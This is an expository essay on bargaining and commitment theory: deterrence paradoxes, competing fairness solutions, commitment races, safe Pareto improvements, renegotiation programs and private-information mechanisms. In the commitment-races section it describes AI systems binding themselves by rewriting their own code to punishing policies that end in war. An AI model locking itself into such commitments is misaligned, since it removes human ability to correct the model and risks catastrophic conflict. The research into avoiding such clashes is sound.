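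In the game with the random draw, with p at 1/2, Alice's program treats $300 as the fair share for a Bob who would have defected. If his program proposes an equal split, hers accepts just under 60% of the time, which brings his average down to $300. But Bob may not agree that he owes anything for a game nobody played. If his program treats half as fair and follows the same rule, it accepts her offer of $300 only about 71% of the time. Averaged over the two roles, he gets about $257 of the $1,000 and she gets $400. The penalty still deters him, but if he defects anyway, Alice is worse off enforcing it than ignoring the defection.

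### Carrying out a threat that has failed

Each refusal costs Alice money when she makes it. On the standard view in game theory, a self-interested responder takes any positive offer, so her threat to refuse $40 is not credible. Subgame perfection rules it out, as it rules out a buyer's threat to spite a seller who has had him fined. A proposer who expects Alice to reason this way will offer her as little as he can.

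A program avoids this difficulty, because it refuses whenever its code requires it to. Governments can't avoid it so easily, and people have argued about it most in connection with nuclear weapons. Suppose a country would lose 100 if attacked and another 100 if it retaliated. Suppose also that a sincere threat to retaliate would cut the chance of an attack from 50% to 5%. The threat would then reduce the country's expected loss from 50 to 0.05 × 200 = 10. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating only raises the loss from 100 to 200. An enemy who expects the country to see this has no reason to fear the threat.

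The economist Thomas Schelling concluded that leaders can sometimes deter an attack better if they don't seem fully rational. Zagare (2023), a political scientist, quotes this conclusion in arguing that the classical theory of deterrence is logically inconsistent, because it assumes rational players and then relies on one of them to retaliate irrationally. He points out that theorists can draw almost any conclusion from inconsistent assumptions, including opposite ones.

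Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asked what a morally good person should do in such a situation. He imagined a defender who can probably prevent a terrible attack, but only by sincerely intending to retaliate in a way that would kill innocent people. If the attack came, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. He drew three paradoxical conclusions:

1. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.
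2. A rational and morally good person can't form this intention, because she knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. A vengeful person can.
3. It may therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself, for example by undergoing a re-education programme that would make her vengeful.

Kavka assumes that people should do whatever has the best expected consequences when a catastrophe is at stake and the risk of doing something inherently evil is small. His first conclusion conflicts with the common belief that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. A man who plans to kill his neighbour at the next insult seems about as bad whether or not the insult comes. But a deterrent intention is unusual because, if it works, it prevents the situation in which the defender would act on it. She can want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

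She could also leave the decision to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Alice's program is such a machine, so she doesn't need to change her own character.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew a defence of retaliation that he had published ten years earlier. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out the original argument, which starts from cases where an agent benefits from intending an act but would not benefit from performing it. Gauthier held that it is rational to form the intention in these cases, and that it is rational to act on a rational intention. The country in the example would therefore retaliate, even though it would by then gain nothing from doing so. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought that this made sense only if a precommitment guaranteed the retaliation.

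David Lewis denied that if it is right to intend to retaliate, it is also right to retaliate. *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) treats forming the intention and later retaliating as separate acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. The officers who stand ready to retaliate would then be both benefactors and fiends, and Lewis saw no need for a single verdict on them. He also thought that the paradox had nothing to do with actual American nuclear policy. It doesn't arise if a government can deter an attack in another way, such as by leaving its response uncertain.

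Gauthier's 1994 condition requires that keeping to a plan leave an agent better off than if she had never adopted it. This rules out most one-off threats. Suppose two farmers share a lane, and one of them plans to stop helping with repairs. The other would rather do all the work than lose the lane, but she threatens to let it decay if he stops. If he stops anyway and she carries out the threat, she loses the lane, which is worse for her than if she had made no threat and done the repairs alone.

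Assurances usually pass this test. If a farmer promises to help with her neighbour's harvest in return for his help with hers, and he helps first, she is still better off after keeping her word than if she had harvested alone. Gauthier applies the same reasoning to a puzzle about a toxin that makes people ill for a day. A rich scholar will pay someone $1 million at midnight if he detects that she sincerely intends to drink the toxin in the morning, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks it. Gauthier holds that she should drink it, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither.

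But the test also rules out some useful promises. Say Bob will help Alice only if she is certain to help him afterwards. Exchanging help turns out to be worth 8 to her with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, and going without is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 to her on average, but if it turns out to be worth nothing, she has to break her word to follow the test. Bob foresees this, and an 80% chance of her help is worth 8 to him while he can get 9 on his own, so he refuses and she ends up with 5.

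Gauthier can still justify carrying out some threats by allowing people to judge whole policies. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on one occasion, yet still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. Or suppose that Alice's reputation for refusing unfair offers earns her an extra $100 in each of 19 deals, and that in the twentieth she has to turn down $500. She is still $1,400 ahead, so she refuses. But she couldn't sincerely threaten to do anything that would cost her more than the $1,900 she had gained, and the threat of a ruinous nuclear war fails for the same reason. Gauthier suspects that threats might never be rational if everyone were fully rational, because their targets could adopt a policy of resisting them.

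MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, points out that, oddly, under the 1994 theory the people who most want to prevent harm can't deter it, because they are so averse to causing more. He suggests that an agent can rationally change her aims so that she cares about keeping promises or punishing attackers for its own sake. She can then carry out her threat without acting against her own values. Schwarz's answer to blackmail was similar.

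An updateless agent would give Gauthier's earlier answer and retaliate, provided that the threat was the best policy in advance. That depends heavily on the estimated chance of an attack despite the threat. In the nuclear example, the threat is worth making if this chance is 5%, but not if it is above 25%, because the expected loss would then exceed the 50 that the country faces without a threat. A government has little evidence for estimating this chance, and a mistake would be disastrous.

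### Telling deterrence from extortion

An agent who reliably carries out her threats can use them to extort others as well as to protect herself. Alice can refuse less than half of the $1,000, but Bob can also refuse less than $900. Several writers have tried to find a test that allows demands like Alice's and excludes demands like Bob's.

One possible test for telling a threat from a warning is whether the speaker would carry out the act even if it had no influence on the other person. A customer who says she will leave unless her supplier cuts his price is giving him a useful warning if she has found a cheaper one, and making a threat if she has not. A borrower should take a bank's talk of repossession seriously, because the bank recovers money by taking the house. But Alice's refusal of $40 counts as a threat, since she would take the money if refusing had no effect on Bob's offers. So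 does prosecuting a thief when the trial costs more than he stole. The test also counts a robber's words as a warning if he would rather shoot an uncooperative victim than leave a witness.

*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* instead compares the victim's options with a default in which the other person does nothing. A blackmailer leaves his victim with two options, both worse for the victim than the default and one better for the blackmailer. In ordinary bargaining, the offer is better than the default.

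Choosing the default is difficult. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a negotiator who asks for concessions because his president is crazy and might do anything. He presents himself as someone trying to help, and the president's behaviour as the default. The paper also describes two people negotiating to trade water and food, who will both die if they don't agree. It is hard to say whether their deaths are the default, since neither would let the talks end that way.

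Alice's policy raises the same problem. If the default is an equal split, she penalises Bob by offering him $300. If the default is the near-zero offer an entirely selfish proposer would make, $300 is a gift and $500 is a reward for cooperating. Bob has the same incentives under both descriptions.

Asking what would happen if the target were certain to refuse separates trade from blackmail, but it does not distinguish Alice's demand for half from Bob's demand for $900. A trader who knew that Bob would never buy would go elsewhere, leaving Bob worse off. Functional decision theorists argue that Bob gains by being known to refuse blackmail, because a blackmailer who knew that he would never pay would leave him alone. But Bob would also gain by being known to refuse Alice's demand for half, because if she were sure that he would never give her more than $100, she would do best to accept it.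 Alice would gain in the same way by being known to refuse his demand for $900.

StrivingForLegibility proposes a fairness test, under which an agent should choose a policy that leads to the best outcome for everyone together if the other side responds in its own interest. Alice's penalty passes this test because Bob's best response is to cooperate. A demand for $900 fails if an equal split is the best outcome, but Bob may rank the outcomes differently. StrivingForLegibility acknowledges that someone could define fairness so that a person with no power is due nothing.

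### Opponents who disagree or do not respond

Players lose more on average from probabilistic rejection as their ideas of fairness diverge. Suppose two people are splitting $100, each believes they are due f dollars, and the proposer asks for f. The responder thinks the proposer is due only 100 − f, so she accepts with a probability just below (100 − f)/f.

| Each believes they are due | Chance of agreement |
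|---|---|
| $50 | 100% |
| $55 | 82% |
| $60 | 67% |
| $75 | 33% |
| $90 | 11% |

Alice could move her standard towards Bob's after a series of failures. But then Bob could gain by being stubborn until she gave way.

Alice's refusals also have to matter to whoever is making the demand. Take a harsher version of Chicken, in which a driver who goes first gets 5, a driver who gives way loses 1, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. If they toss a coin for priority, each averages 2. Now suppose the other driver has committed himself to going straight. Alice can swerve 97% of the time, so that he averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than he would have averaged by tossing the coin. She averages −3.97. If she is facing a boulder rolling down the road instead, the 3% chance of a crash deters nothing, so she should swerve every time and lose only 1.

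Alice therefore needs to know why an opponent won't yield. A company can send a representative who has no authority to lower its price, so refusing his offer won't change it. Defenders of probabilistic rejection say that she should respond to the company, which chose him in order to influence people like her. This is good advice if she can tell that the company did so, but if she can't, she may give in to a disguised threat or crash into a boulder that nobody put there to influence her.

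The same problem applies to a general policy of ignoring threats. Alice wants Bob to know that she will refuse whatever he does, so that he has no reason to threaten her. Bob wants her to know that he will carry out his threat whatever she does, so that she has no reason to resist. Each has the same motive not to respond to the other's choice, and if neither responds, Bob makes the threat, Alice refuses, and he carries it out.

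## When the parties imagine different mechanisms

An imagined mechanism coordinates people only if they imagine the same one. Suppose two people each sincerely work out what a fair arbitrator would decide, but they picture arbitrators who follow different rules. Each may then claim more than the other will give up, so they deadlock without either making a threat.

### Two fair ways to divide $100

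Alice and Bob have $100 to divide, and get nothing if they can't agree. Alice values every dollar equally. Bob values each dollar up to the fiftieth and none after that, perhaps because he has a $50 debt to pay off and no other use for money. Both know all of this.

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, maximises the product of the parties' gains. If Bob gets b dollars and b is at most 50, the product is (100 − b) × b, which is largest when b is 50. Giving him more would cost Alice money without benefiting him, so the Nash solution gives each of them $50.

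In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most they could hope for. Alice could hope for $100 and Bob for $50, so the rule gives her $66.67 and him $33.33, two thirds of each maximum.

Bob can defend the Nash solution by pointing out that if he valued every dollar, both rules would give $50 each. His indifference to further dollars only removes outcomes nobody would have chosen, and Nash required that removing such outcomes not change the answer. Alice can reply that what each of them stood to gain should count. Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped Nash's requirement and asked instead that a player never lose because the range of possible deals has expanded in her favour. Both rules waste no gains, treat people in identical positions identically, and give the same answer whatever units the parties use to measure their gains.

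| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | $50 | $50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | $66.67 | $33.33 |
| Each insists on the rule that favours them | $0 | $0 |
| Each settles for the rule that favours the other | $50 | $33.33 |

If each party insists on the rule that favors it, they claim $116.67 between them and get nothing. With probabilistic rejection, they would still agree about 70% of the time. More computing power wouldn't help, because neither has miscalculated.

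### Commitment races

Someone who sees such a clash coming may try to win it by committing herself first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when everyone tries this. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash.

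Suppose Alice can bind herself to take no less than $66.67, and Bob can bind himself to take no less than $50. Whoever finds that the other is already committed gives way. If neither is committed, they split the difference, so that she gets $58.33 and he gets $41.67. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob has already committed himself. Her options are then worth:

Commit now: 0.9 × $66.67 = $60

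Wait and see: 0.1 × $50 + 0.9 × $58.33 = $57.50

If Bob thinks the same about her, he expects $45 from committing and about $40.80 from waiting. Both commit, and both get nothing.

Committing stops being worthwhile for Alice once she thinks the chance that Bob has committed is above one in seven. If a clash would also cost her $100, the limit falls to about one in twenty. The danger is therefore greatest among agents who don't much mind a clash or who are sure the other side will yield.

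For Kokotajlo, the race depends on how much each agent has learned about the other by the time it decides, not on clock time. An agent that works out the other's commitment by pure reasoning is in the same position as one that received a message, and will give way if that looks best. Thinking for longer can therefore be a disadvantage, which gives agents a motive to commit before they have thought the matter through. In one of his examples, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and bind themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so when they meet years later they fight a war.

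One might object that people rarely fight over threats today. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could commit itself by changing its code, whereas a person can hardly decide on a whim to stay resolved for life. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputation. He is not certain that the problem is large.

### Why updateless agents still race

An updateless agent might seem to lose nothing by taking time to think, because when it has to act, it can work out what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to, and do that.

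Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts part of this argument. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he writes that it would prevent commitments that are merely hasty. An agent that adopted the Nash solution only because it had never heard of the alternative could reconsider. But he thinks the deeper problem remains, because an updateless agent still has a reason to keep its demands independent of the other agent's.

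Suppose Alice is updateless and learns that Bob has committed himself to $50. She could take the $50, but she is choosing a policy. If Bob can predict that she gives way to commitments, he will always make one, so giving way is worth $50 to her. If 10% of people in Bob's place commit themselves regardless and the rest yield to her, standing firm is worth $60. She therefore stands firm and gets nothing from this particular Bob. He can reason the same way about her, since giving way is worth $33.33 to him and standing firm is worth $45.

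Two updateless agents are then back to playing Chicken without responding to what they learn about each other. Each will demand more if it initially believed the other would probably yield, and their initial beliefs may not be compatible. DiGiovanni also doubts that agents could easily convince each other that they are updateless, since ignoring what one has learned is bad practice in most other decisions.

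For the same reason, DiGiovanni doubts that probabilistic rejection is a complete answer. It works only if the other side takes the policy as given and chooses the best response to it, but Bob has as much reason to keep his demands independent of Alice's as she has to keep hers independent of his.

DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. He criticizes people who treat this as certain.

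### Penalties that shrink as ideas of fairness converge

Parties who can't agree on what is fair might still agree to keep their losses from the dispute small. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one.

His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players get 12 each by always cooperating and 8 each by always defecting. Suppose Alice considers 12 each fair. She should turn down a deal that gives her 11 and Bob 13, because accepting it would reward him for a self-serving idea of fairness. She can accept one that gives her 10 and him 11. Bob may sincerely believe he was due 13, but he has gained nothing by saying so, and both do better than 8.

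To apply this rule to the $100, suppose that for every dollar Alice accepts below her own idea of her fair share, Bob must get at least k dollars less than her idea of his. Bob follows the same rule in reverse. Let g be the amount by which their claims exceed the sum available, here $16.67. Solving the two conditions together, each of them gets what *the other* considers their fair share, less a penalty of

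kg/(1 − k)

If k is 0.1, the penalty is $1.85. Alice gets $48.15, Bob gets $31.48, and about $20 is wasted. With probabilistic rejection, they would average about $41.70 and $29.20, so both prefer this rule. If their claims exceeded the sum by only $2, they would waste $2.44. As their ideas of fairness converge, the loss approaches zero. The programs in StrivingForLegibility's story lost 4% of their gains to a rule of this kind.

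In a comment on the essay, the researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested leaving out the penalty. With k at zero, Alice gets $50 and Bob gets $33.33, which is better for both. But then Alice's claim has no effect on her own share, and another commenter objected that she could cut Bob's share out of spite, or threaten to, without losing anything. A small penalty prevents this by making higher claims reduce her own share. With k at 0.1, every extra dollar Alice claims costs her about 11 cents.

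Another reason Yudkowsky wanted a penalty is that some people are pushovers who give in to any claim. If k is zero, claiming more pays even if Alice meets a pushover only occasionally. With a penalty, each extra dollar she claims gains her a dollar from a pushover but loses her k/(1 − k) dollars with anyone else, so claiming more pays only if pushovers make up more than a share k of the people she meets. A lower k wastes less when two honest people disagree but gives less protection against dishonest claims.

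The penalty also has to take account of Bob's other options. If he can make the same reduced deal with somebody else, he may end up with more than his fair share. The rule also doesn't specify how to find the fair split, and Yudkowsky assumes each agent has some way to identify it. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised the proposal by giving each player a set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

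Both sides have to agree to use the rule, and DiGiovanni points out that one of them may refuse, for the same reason as with a simulated war. Once a destructive fight is ruled out, the other side has less to lose by demanding more.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A third approach makes the disagreement less harmful without trying to resolve it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers players who each have a representative play a game for them. The players trust their representatives' skill but have no idea how the representatives will play. They may jointly instruct the representatives to use only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently than the players do. New instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they leave no player worse off, however the representatives would have played, and leave someone better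 off in at least one case.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that representatives never take a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the other side does. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs, as the original game and the token game in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* do.

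*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which the players can also pay each other. Each player can dare or swerve. Bob can also concede, which gives Alice 8 and Bob 0. Bob would never concede for his own benefit, because swerving gives him more whatever Alice does. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, so the players can use it in an agreement. They first play a token game by writing "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, and have committed to act on the result as follows.

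| On the slips | Ordinary payoffs | New payoffs | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only Alice dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 3 |
| Only Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so Alice and Bob have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Suppose each is sure that the other will swerve. Both expect 5 from the ordinary game, so neither would accept a coin toss for priority, which is worth 3 on average. Both can accept the token game without agreeing on who should give way or what would happen in the ordinary game, because each still expects 5. When both then dare, each loses 2 instead of 9.

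The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, which doesn't follow from rationality. Chicken has several equilibria, and rational players could settle on a different one when the payoffs shrink. The assumption is a reasonable guess about players who care only about payoffs, since a change of scale gives them nothing new to consider.

Safe improvements also don't always exist. In a Chicken without the option to concede, where every outcome except the crash is worth 6 in total, Alice and Bob can't create any extra value to share by paying each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that they sell a security to an outsider. If both slips say "dare", the players play an outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing and pay the outsider 24, which leaves each of them at −9, the same as in a crash. A buyer who expects each player to dare one time in six will pay up to 24/36, or 2/3, for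 the security. The players divide the price equally and keep it whatever the slips say. They must not have made other commitments before the sale, because they could use those commitments to make a clash more likely and so raise the price.

In tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, allowing payments made safe improvements considerably more common and larger. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, because a game often has several safe improvements that favour different players, and payments let the players shift gains from one to the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this choice the SPI selection problem. Alice and Bob may avoid their original disagreement but still disagree about which safe improvement to use.

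Someone choosing a mechanism for others can use the same idea. Whether it is better to let Alice and Bob play Chicken or to give each of them $5 may depend on which equilibrium they would reach. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes how to identify cases in which one game is better than another however the players would select equilibria. Two people who imagine different mechanisms could use this method to settle on a third, but only if it is safely better for both.

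### Renegotiation between programs

The selection problem takes a simple form in the programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues studied, because they abandon a clash only if their rules pick the same replacement. Suppose Alice and Bob are the employers in the scheduling example, with payoffs of 3 and 1 respectively for the first slot, 1 and 3 for the second, and 1 each for the third.

The assistants can fail to agree on a slot even though they read each other's code. Suppose Alice thinks Bob has probably submitted a program that chooses the second slot but switches to the first if the other program always chooses the first. Her best reply is a program that always chooses the first. Bob has the corresponding belief about her, so he submits one that always chooses the second, and they don't meet. Each program is the best choice given its owner's belief, but not against the program it actually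 faces. Game theorists call this a subjective equilibrium.

To make agreement more likely, each program can list a set of outcomes it would accept in place of a clash. If the two sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to pick an outcome from the overlap for which no other outcome there is better for both. In the $100 problem, Alice's program might accept her preferred split of $66.67 and $33.33, along with anything that gives neither of them more. Bob's could do the same with $50 each. The best outcome in the overlap gives Alice $50 and Bob $33.33, as in Armstrong's rule.

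The programs need the same rule for picking from the overlap, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to fight over which one. A player who dislikes a rule can adjust her list until that rule gives the result she wanted from another, so the choice is a matter of convention, like choosing a programming language.

Alice may not want to list so much, however. If she hopes that Bob's program will accept her favourite outcome, she risks getting less by offering him something better. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore ask how much a purely selfish player can afford to offer. In the scheduling case, the argument runs as follows:

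1. Alice's program holds out for the first slot. If Bob gives in, he gets 1.
2. She adds the third slot to her list, but only against programs with which she would otherwise get less than 1. This condition stops the third slot from displacing a better deal.
3. The third slot is also worth 1 to Bob. It gives him no more than he would get by giving in, so he has no new reason to hold out.
4. Bob can safely make the same addition. The two lists then overlap, and both players get at least 1.

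If Alice offered to take turns instead, each would average 2. Bob could then gain by holding out, so she might lose her chance of getting 3.

An outcome is efficient if neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In general, each player can secure the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome, so neither does worse than they would by surrendering completely. The economist Matthew Rabin named this pair of lowest payoffs the Pareto meet minimum.

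The value of this guarantee depends on what a failed negotiation costs. In the $100 problem, every efficient division gives Alice at least $50, because Bob has no use for more than $50. One efficient division gives Bob nothing, so he is guaranteed only $0. If both valued every dollar, the guarantee would be $0 for each, no better than failing to agree. But if failure meant a fight that cost each of them $40, the same guarantee would save each at least $40, though it would not settle how they divide the money.

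The theorem assumes that programs can read one another precisely and that the players know one another's payoffs. As in the theorem on when players choose to renegotiate, the players must favour renegotiating when they lose nothing by it, and be certain that nobody will punish them for it. Each must also be certain that the other's program will respond to her extra offers, if at all, only by adding similar offers of its own. This last assumption is the easiest to doubt, because if Bob knows that Alice's program will rescue him from a clash, he has less to lose by demanding more.

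Further rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily improve the guarantee, even if each round has to make both players strictly better off. Suppose each player thinks the other will probably offer almost everything in the last round. Both then make the smallest concessions they can before then, and they finish barely above the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of rounds.

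### "Equilibrium" as a frame for AI bargaining

Game theorists usually predict that players will reach a Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, argues that this is a misleading way to think about bargaining between advanced AI systems. He asks why systems that have no private information and can make any conditional commitment credible would ever make incompatible demands, and goes through three ways they might avoid doing so.

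Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice can foresee this, and may add a clause that demands more if he looked, because he was then probably planning to adapt to whatever he found. Bob then has to either look, which avoids a clash but may get him a poor deal, or commit to a program without looking, which risks a clash.

Bob could instead submit a program that lowers its demands whenever they turn out to be incompatible with Alice's, but she has the same reason to add a clause that demands more from such programs. Renegotiation programs avoid this problem because they renegotiate only if the other program made the same demands it would have made without the offer to renegotiate. If the other program raises its demands in response to the offer, they don't renegotiate.

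Finally, Alice and Bob might reason so similarly that each can treat their own choice as settling the other's. DiGiovanni thinks a shared decision theory isn't enough for this, because Alice and Bob might still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

In the first two cases, an agent has a reason not to find out what the other will do before it commits. But Nash equilibrium requires players to be right about what the others will do. As far as DiGiovanni knows, standard justifications for predicting Nash equilibrium don't address this incentive to avoid learning. An agent that learned enough to make the prediction reliable might only put itself in a worse equilibrium.

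Economists have shown that, under some conditions, rational players who learn from experience come to play an equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that past dealings may be a poor guide to a single negotiation with far higher stakes, especially if the other party has been revising its beliefs since. He also expects rational agents to fall into several clusters, with each agent able to predict only the others in its own cluster. An agent that uses the Nash solution and one that uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution could be in different clusters without either being irrational.

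He recommends treating each agent as an individual making a decision under uncertainty, instead of looking for an equilibrium. The other agent's choice is then an unknown fact about the world, like the weather. The researcher asks what beliefs the agent could plausibly hold about that choice, why it would hold them, and which commitment looks best given those beliefs. Schelling's focal points, options that stand out to everyone, fit into this approach as a possible source of such beliefs, as does the study of which beliefs survive competition.

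DiGiovanni is equally wary of explanations such as "Bob doesn't want anyone to exploit him" or "Bob reasons as if he moves first". Taken literally, the second suggests that Bob should ignore every offer of a safe Pareto improvement, because accepting one would mean responding to Alice. But it gives no reason to think he would do worse by accepting. To find out, one has to trace what Alice's program would do if he accepted and what it would do if he didn't.

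The argument doesn't imply that conflict is likely, and DiGiovanni says that clashes are neither inevitable nor required by rationality. The argument also doesn't make prediction hopeless. The guarantee for renegotiating programs assumes only that each player holds certain beliefs about how the other will respond to an offer, and researchers can examine and dispute those beliefs. It doesn't assume that anyone plays a Nash equilibrium or correctly forecasts the other side's demands.

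## Private information, and conversation in place of a mediator

The bargainers described so far mostly know what the others want, but most mechanisms exist because people don't know this. An auctioneer takes bids because he can't tell what the lamp is worth to each bidder. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to act on the result of an auction that never takes place. Alice can't work out who would have won unless she can predict Bob's bid, and if she can predict it, she doesn't need an auction to find out what he would pay. Imagining the auction then gives her only a rule for choosing an outcome.

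Suppose the two robots that need the same charging point each know only what a charge is worth to themselves, and that each value is independently and equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $10. In a real second-price auction, the robot with the higher value would win. Without bids, each robot might go to the charging point only if its own value is above the average, $5. Both would then turn up a quarter of the time, and neither would turn up another quarter of the time. More computing power would not help, because neither robot can work out the other's value from what it knows.

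When both robots knew that the values were $5 and $3, the imagined auction only had to settle who charged and who paid what. Any payment from $3 to $5 would have left both at least as well off as if the second robot had charged. A second-price auction sets the payment at $3, while splitting the difference sets it at $4, so imagining the same mechanism gives the robots a shared rule for choosing the payment.

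### A buyer and a seller

Even a real mechanism has limits when values are private. Suppose Alice owns a bicycle that Bob might buy. Each knows how much the bicycle is worth to them, but knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. They should trade whenever Bob's value is higher, which happens half the time. His value then exceeds Alice's by $33.33 on average, so making all of these trades would create an average gain of $16.67 per pair.

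One natural procedure is for both to write down a price and to trade at the midpoint if Bob's price is at least as high as Alice's. Honesty is not an equilibrium here. By asking for more than the bicycle is worth to her, Alice raises the price whenever they do trade, and Bob lowers it by offering less. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium with these prices:

Alice asks: 2/3 of her value, plus $25

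Bob offers: 2/3 of his value, plus $8.33

If the bicycle is worth $40 to her and $60 to him, she asks $51.67 and he offers $48.33, so they miss a trade that would have created $20. In general, they trade only if Bob's value is at least $25 higher than hers. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the possible gains, because the trades they miss are the least valuable ones. On average they create $14.06.

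Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other procedure does better on average in this case. Their general theorem concerns four aims:

1. Each party does best by reporting honestly if the other does.
2. Neither party expects to lose by taking part, whatever their own value.
3. No outsider puts in money.
4. The parties trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, and only then.

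No mechanism achieves all four if the two values are independent, each can lie anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap. By the revelation principle, this applies to haggling as well as to sealed reports.

The difficulty is that honesty has to pay. Suppose Bob's value is $61. If he pretended it was $60, an efficient mechanism would give him the bicycle 60% of the time, and he would gain a dollar more each time than a buyer whose value really was $60. The mechanism must therefore leave him at least 60 cents better off than that buyer. Adding up these steps from $0, a buyer with value b must gain at least b²/200 dollars, which averages $16.67 over all buyers. Sellers need another $16.67 for the same reason. But trade creates only $16.67 in total, so an outsider would have to supply the rest. In general, the smallest subsidy that works is

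∫ (1 − B(t)) · S(t) dt

where B(t) and S(t) are the probabilities that the buyer's and the seller's values are below t, and the integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest.

The theorem depends on its assumptions about the parties' possible values and about who owns the good. If the seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. Ohio State University's lecture notes *Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading"* describe a procedure for two people who each own half of the good. Both report their values for the whole good, and whoever reports more buys the other half for a third of that reported value. If the values are $90 and $30, the first person pays $30 for a half worth $45 to the buyer and $15 to the seller. Neither person knows beforehand whether they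 will buy or sell, so the temptation to understate offsets the temptation to overstate, and the procedure achieves all four aims.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that an extra dollar matters equally to a person however much money they have. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse or if their wealth affects their choices enough. They also cite earlier proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

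With a little communication, an imagined mechanism can come fairly close to the limit. Alice and Bob's prospects are symmetrical, so each can work out without talking that $50 is the obvious price. They then only have to tell each other yes or no, and an honest answer is always best. They trade a quarter of the time and together gain $50 on average when they do. That is an average of $12.50 per pair, compared with $14.06 under the best possible mechanism.

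### Replacing a mediator with messages

For more complicated rules, a mediator could collect everyone's private information and announce the result. If the players have no mediator they all trust, they can try to do the same by sending one another messages. Game theorists call this cheap talk because the messages are not binding and sending them does not directly affect anyone's payoff.

The basic tool is secret sharing, invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. Suppose a household values a bridge at 4 and wants to share this number among three people so that any two can recover it but one alone learns nothing. The household picks a slope at random, say 3, and uses the line 4 + 3x, with arithmetic that wraps round at 11 as a clock's does at 12. The three people get the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 2 (13 wraps round to 2). Two points determine a line, so any two people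 can find its height at x = 0, which is the secret. The person holding 7 learns nothing, because for every possible secret there is exactly one slope that gives 7. To require m people instead of two, the household uses a random polynomial of degree m − 1.

People can also calculate with shares. A second household values the bridge at 5, uses the line 5 + 2x, and hands out the shares 7, 9 and 0. Each person adds their two shares, which gives 3, 8 and 2. These sums lie on the line 9 + 5x, so when the three people pool them, they learn that the bridge is worth 9 to the two households together, without learning what it is worth to either. By exchanging more messages, they can also multiply shared numbers, which lets them carry out any calculation a mediator's computer could, such as finding the highest bid.

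Self-interested people may refuse to pool their shares at the end. *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard* explains that if all the players are rational, nobody will send their share and the secret will stay hidden. A player who wants to learn the secret, and would prefer that the others not learn it, gains nothing by sending a share.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, by Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, solves this by adding dummy rounds, which builds on a method by Halpern and Teague. In each round, the shares encode the real secret with probability α and otherwise encode zero, and nobody can tell which until everyone has sent their share. If anyone holds back, the exchange ends for good. Suppose learning the secret along with everyone else is worth 10, learning it alone is worth 50, and not learning it is worth nothing. Holding back is then worth 50α on average, compared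 with 10 for sending, so everyone sends their shares if α is at most 1/5. At α = 1/5, the exchange takes five rounds on average.

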